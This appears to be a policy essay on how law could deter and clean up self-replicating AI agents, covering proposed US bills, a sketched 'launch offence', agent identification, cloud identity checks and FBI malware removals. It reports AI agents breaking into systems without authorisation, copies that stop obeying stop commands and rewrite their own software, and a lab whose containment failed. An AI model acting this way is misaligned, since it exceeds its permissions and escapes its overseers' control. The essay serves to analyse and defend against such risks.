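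American politicians have proposed many AI bills since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked lawyers whether existing hacking law covers such incidents. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not look to bring a charge under that law. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI had told the agents to break in.

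In early October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would close part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would apply hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". In this summary, "recklessly" describes the agent, which legally has no state of mind, and "knowingly" may describe only the act of running it. If so, an operator could be guilty of a break-in he had no reason to expect. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley himself describes a narrower rule, under which users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". Morris's appeal involved a similar dispute over the word "intentionally".

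On either reading, the bill would help with a case that computer crime law may miss, in which a user tells an agent to stay online and risks a break-in without intending one. The bill would not apply to copies on rented servers unless one of them hacked something.

Other bills would punish an intention or a capability. A Michigan bill from June 2025 would make it a felony to possess, develop, deploy or modify an AI system with intent to commit another crime, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The sentence would be eight years in prison. A thief could be guilty before his worm reached its first machine, but an owner whose agents sell translations would not be guilty, because he has no criminal intent. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 589* would make it a felony to intentionally design AI software capable of causing injury or death. That might cover many general-purpose models, whether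 or not they can spread.

The proposed bans on superintelligence carry the heaviest penalties. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. It covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to Office of Sen. Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The official summary does not mention replication. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel named replication among the dangers when he proposed a similar ban, Pinsent Masons reported. But a worm can spread using a model far too weak to count as superintelligent.

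Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to punishing someone for giving up control. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would create criminal penalties for employees who disable kill switches and for people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A new agency would issue licences, but it would focus on four large American AI companies, so someone using an open-weight model at home probably wouldn't need one.

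### What the offence would need

A law against launching would have to define the act, the launcher's state of mind and the safeguard he failed to provide. One version would make a person guilty if he:

1. starts an AI system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines;
2. intends it to do so, or knows of a serious risk that it will; and
3. has not taken reasonable steps to make sure that he can stop every copy.

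The first element should also cover agents like automatons, whose copies send their prompts to a model elsewhere. Otherwise a launcher could avoid the offence by keeping the model on one server. A person who only publishes such software has not launched an agent, and making publication an offence could apply to every developer of an open-weight model. Michigan's bill suggests a narrower rule, under which a supplier would be guilty only if he intended another person to use the AI system to commit a crime (Michigan Legislature, 2025).

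The second element is about copying, not harm. This matters for the people Dean Ball describes who plan to release swarms of agents because they believe computation can never be unsafe. An offence that requires awareness of harm may not cover them, but they know that the agents will copy themselves and that nobody will be able to stop the agents.

The third element leads to different outcomes for the three owners of rented agents introduced earlier. Anna is innocent because she can stop her copies, while Ben is guilty because he deleted his keys and left out any stop command. Clara's copies stopped checking for her stop message, but she has a defence if she tested the message properly before the launch, including on copies that had rewritten their own software. As with the termination principle, legislators would also have to decide how quickly a stop must work.

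Research needs a narrow exemption. The Toronto and Palisade researchers would not have been guilty if they could reliably stop every copy. The case is harder when a laboratory wrongly believes its test environment is sealed, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, so the exemption should require researchers to test the containment before they rely on it.

| Launcher | Intends copying or knows the risk | Has taken reasonable steps to be able to stop every copy | Guilty of launching |
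|---|---|---|---|
| Thief whose worm has no stop command | yes | no | yes |
| Thief whose worm has a reliable stop command | yes | yes | no, but guilty of hacking |
| Ben, who gives up control of rented agents | yes | no | yes |
| Anna, who keeps control of rented agents | yes | yes | no |
| Hobbyist who has read that his agent may copy itself | yes | no | yes |
| Hobbyist who never considered it | no | no | no |

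A launch offence makes the thief guilty earlier but otherwise changes little for him. It matters more for hobbyists, because when an agent decides by itself to commit a crime, there may be nobody who is guilty of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this is unjust to the victim and leaves no deterrent. The offence avoids this problem by punishing the hobbyist for starting something he couldn't stop, whatever it did later.

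But it applies only if he knew of the risk. Elimu Kajunju, one of the lawyers Johnson interviewed, argues that after three or four agentic hacks, AI companies can no longer say they didn't know their products could do this. That argument is fair for companies but weaker for a hobbyist, who may not follow the news. Legislators could make carelessness enough for a conviction, but they would then be punishing people for failing to read the documentation, so a fine would be more suitable than prison. An essay in Tech Policy Press proposes a new offence for autonomous systems, but it is a corporate offence, so it would not cover most hobbyists.

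With this offence in law, premise 3 of the division-of-labour argument (that misuse law forbids every seriously harmful launch) would hold for owners like Ben. Premise 2 would also be easier to defend, because giving up control of the agents would itself count as a wrongful use. A minister who can authorise the launch would still escape punishment. Someone who launches from a country without the offence might escape too, since extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries. A conviction also wouldn't stop copies that are already running.

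### Ball's identification scheme

A launch offence also needs a defendant. In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes that every AI agent carry a unique, lasting identifier, much as an American keeps one Social Security number for life. His scheme works differently for different agents:

- If an agent works for a person, everyone it deals with should be able to see whose agent it is. The person could then answer for negligent or malicious use.
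- If an agent has no human behind it, it should have an identifier of its own. Businesses could trade with it while it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, they could blacklist it and the authorities could freeze its assets.

Human users would need identifiers too. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, so people could still run anonymous social media accounts, perhaps with proof that the account holder is human. But he would probably not let anyone rent large-scale computing anonymously. He would also bar AI agents with no responsible human from buying houses or operating bulldozers, at least by default.

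Ball hasn't settled whether the identifier should belong to the individual agent or to its model. If it belonged to the model, enough crimes by agents running on that model could put every self-sovereign agent that used it on the blacklist. He thinks this would give AI agents that do research at AI companies a reason to make their successors behave well. It would also punish lawful agents for other agents' crimes.

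The scheme as Ball describes it does not solve Ben's case. Ben could release his agents, register them as having no human behind them and walk away. They would have identifiers, but nobody would have to answer for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registration system for government departments that handles this better. Each agent would have a founding record naming the legal person who created it, and each copy would have to be registered when it is made. The department's policy would also state whether an agent may copy itself and how often. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that an unregistered copy could claim public funds in the department's name, and no legal person could be identified as responsible.

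An American bill includes part of Ball's plan. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would set up a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). CyberScoop reports that companies providing agents would have to link each one to its human operator's identity. The bill is mainly about agents that shop or post for consumers on large platforms. Someone who builds an agent from an open-weight model may have no provider to register it.

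Ball admits that the infrastructure for his scheme is nowhere near ready. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and thinks a private company or non-profit might have to build it.

### Whether a ban would create more criminals

Ball prefers identification to a full ban on self-sovereign agents because he thinks a ban would push them into crime, since they would still have to pay for computing but could not sell their work lawfully. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade worse.

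His argument depends on how many launches the ban prevents. Suppose that without a ban people would launch 1,000 agents, of which 100 turn to crime. If a ban prevents 800 launches and half of the remaining 200 agents turn to crime, there are still 100 criminal agents. A ban that prevented fewer launches could easily increase crime, while one that prevented more could reduce it even if most of the remaining agents were criminal. Nobody has data on how many launches a ban would prevent or what share of the remaining agents would turn to crime. The drug comparison also fits agents that are already running better than it fits future launches, since a person who doesn't want to break the law may decide not to launch an agent.

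Blacklisting has a similar drawback. A blacklisted agent cannot earn money lawfully either, so by Ball's reasoning it has a strong incentive to keep committing crimes. The scheme reduces crime only if the threat of blacklisting deters enough agents beforehand, or if freezing their assets leaves blacklisted agents unable to pay for servers.

Ball would reply that self-sovereign AI is inevitable whatever the law says, even if it bans open-weight models. One reader of his essay was outraged that people building dangerous systems keep calling the outcome inevitable. Another commented that an identity system establishes who is accountable for a decision but not whether it was right, and that settling the first question can make the second seem settled too. This applies to Ben, because having his name on every copy wouldn't make the agents any easier to stop.

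### Checking who rents the computers

Unlike most software, advanced AI models are expensive to run, and Ball calls this the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. The companies that rent out computers are therefore well placed to check their customers' identities.

The United States has no general requirement that cloud companies verify who rents their computers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized them. The proposal would not have required companies to verify American customers.

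India has gone further. Since 2022 it has required cloud companies and data centres to record customers' validated names and addresses and why they are renting. The companies must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Chinese cloud companies require real-name registration for servers in mainland China. The European Union appears to have no general equivalent for cloud customers. Someone who wants to launch a self-spreading AI can therefore choose a country with weak rules, or a service such as Conway Cloud that asks for no identity documents.

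A threshold for "large-scale" computing would leave another gap. A model that fits on one GPU costs about $2 an hour to run, or $48 a day. An agent that runs one copy at each of 50 hosting companies would spend $2,400 a day, but each company would see only a small customer. The companies would have to pool their records to notice, and both hosts and customers may object to sharing that much information. Launchers can also use stolen identities or pay someone else to open the accounts.

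Even so, an identity check would give investigators a name to start from, and it would slow the copying, because each new account would need a person willing to lend an identity. This partly repairs premise 4, that misuse law can act in time and stop the copies. The check works best against owners like Ben who rent openly. A thief whose worm runs on stolen machines never opens an account, and a government can issue its agents whatever identities they need.

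### How courts let police delete malware

When copies are on hijacked computers, somebody has to remove them, and the owners often don't know they are there. American courts have several times allowed investigators to remove malware from such computers. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge issue a warrant to remotely access computers in five or more judicial districts if someone has damaged them without authorization. Before that, investigators generally needed a separate warrant in each district. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners but don't need their consent.

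In August 2023 the FBI and its partners abroad used this approach against Qakbot, malware that criminals used to install ransomware. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download a program that uninstalled the malware. The agencies announced no arrests, and criminals were distributing new versions of Qakbot within months.

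The version of PlugX that spread through USB drives is closer to a worm whose launcher is gone. The Justice Department says the Chinese government paid hackers to develop it. The hackers appear to have abandoned its control server, but the copies kept spreading. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. Over the next six months, infected machines contacted it from about 2.5 million addresses.

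The PlugX malware happened to include a command to delete itself. French police and Sekoia developed a way to send that command, and the FBI tested it before using it in the United States. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and by the time the last expired in January 2025, it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Because removal doesn't require arresting the hackers first, it is the only one of the three repairs that works when a state is behind the launch, as long as the infected machines are in a country willing to clean them.

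### Copies that have no common address

Both operations relied on infected computers contacting servers that investigators could take over or imitate, and on the malware obeying commands from those servers. A worm that carries its own model may not contact such servers or obey commands from them.

Copies of an AI agent may also differ from one another. Investigators could test PlugX's delete command in advance because its copies worked the same way, but an agent that rewrites its own software might keep its files in a different place on each machine. A removal program that worked on one machine could then miss the files on another or damage something else there.

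At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which is easy to find on a server. But anyone can download the model, so thousands of lawful customers may store the same file. A hosting company that deleted every copy would mostly harm innocent people, so it has to identify the self-spreading agent by its behavior and the software around the model.

Rented servers are physically easier to clean than stolen ones, since the hosting company can close the account and wipe the disk. However, Rule 41's provision for warrants covering many districts applies to computers that somebody has damaged without authorization, and Ben paid for his servers and damaged nothing. The company can close his account if its terms allow it, but a court has no obvious ground for ordering it to. An agent that sells translations may also hold its customers' documents and money,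 so a judge might want to hear from those customers before approving deletion. A launch offence would give investigators a crime to cite, though Rule 41 would probably need amending as well.

The speed of removal also matters. If removal deletes a share p of the copies and the rest keep doubling every T days, the population recovers after T × log₂(1/(1 − p)) days. Deleting 90 per cent of a population that doubles every 50 days sets it back about 166 days. For a worm that doubles every three days, deleting 90 per cent would set it back 10 days and deleting 99 per cent would set it back 20. The PlugX warrants covered about five months, which was quick enough for an old worm but would be much too slow for one that doubles every three days.

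Two House bills would help with detection and shutdown, but mostly in other cases. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order emergency shutdowns, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for failing to comply, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Training Qwen3.6-27B probably took roughly 4 million GPU-hours, or about $8 million at $2 an hour. Even if the law covered its developer, the company could not shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

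The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to the thief's victims. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, 2026) explains that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems. The bill aims to help them find and stop these agents. It would do less about Ben's agents, which run on servers he has permission to use.

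Removing the copies fixes premise 4 where the authorities can identify them and have legal power over the machines. Removal still fails against a thief if his worm spreads faster than the authorities can find it, or keeps enough copies in countries that won't help. It also fails against Ben for as long as his agents do nothing illegal and some company is willing to host them.

### Papernot's recommendations

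Nicolas Papernot, who led the team behind the Toronto worm, doesn't expect any policy to bring the risk to zero. In an AFP interview published by The Standard, he said that many people don't install available security updates in time. AI also makes neglected machines worth attacking. A human hacker wouldn't spend time on a café's old laptop, but a worm can use it as a base for reaching more interesting targets.

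He recommends three measures for the very short term. Developers should first test AI models offline, to understand how they behave before exposing critical infrastructure to them. An international body should standardise how developers train and contain models. Reporting security incidents should be mandatory, because the public currently learns only what AI developers choose to release.

Offline testing and containment standards mainly address accidents at AI companies. Testing could also show, before a model is published, that it is good at spreading. But someone who deliberately launches a self-spreading AI using a published model won't follow a testing standard.

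Halstead and Righetti's survey also asked about giving trusted defenders four months with an unrestricted model before the public could download it. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted four months was long enough. As Papernot's remarks about updates suggest, defenders can find a flaw in that time but may not get everyone to fix it.

Mandatory reporting would do most to help with a deliberate launch. Papernot says researchers now spend much of their time working out what a threat is before they can develop a defence, and incident reports would shorten that work. But Ben and the thief won't report themselves, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn what they did with it. Hosting companies and the owners of infected machines are more likely to see the copies, so a reporting duty that covered only AI developers would miss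 many launches.
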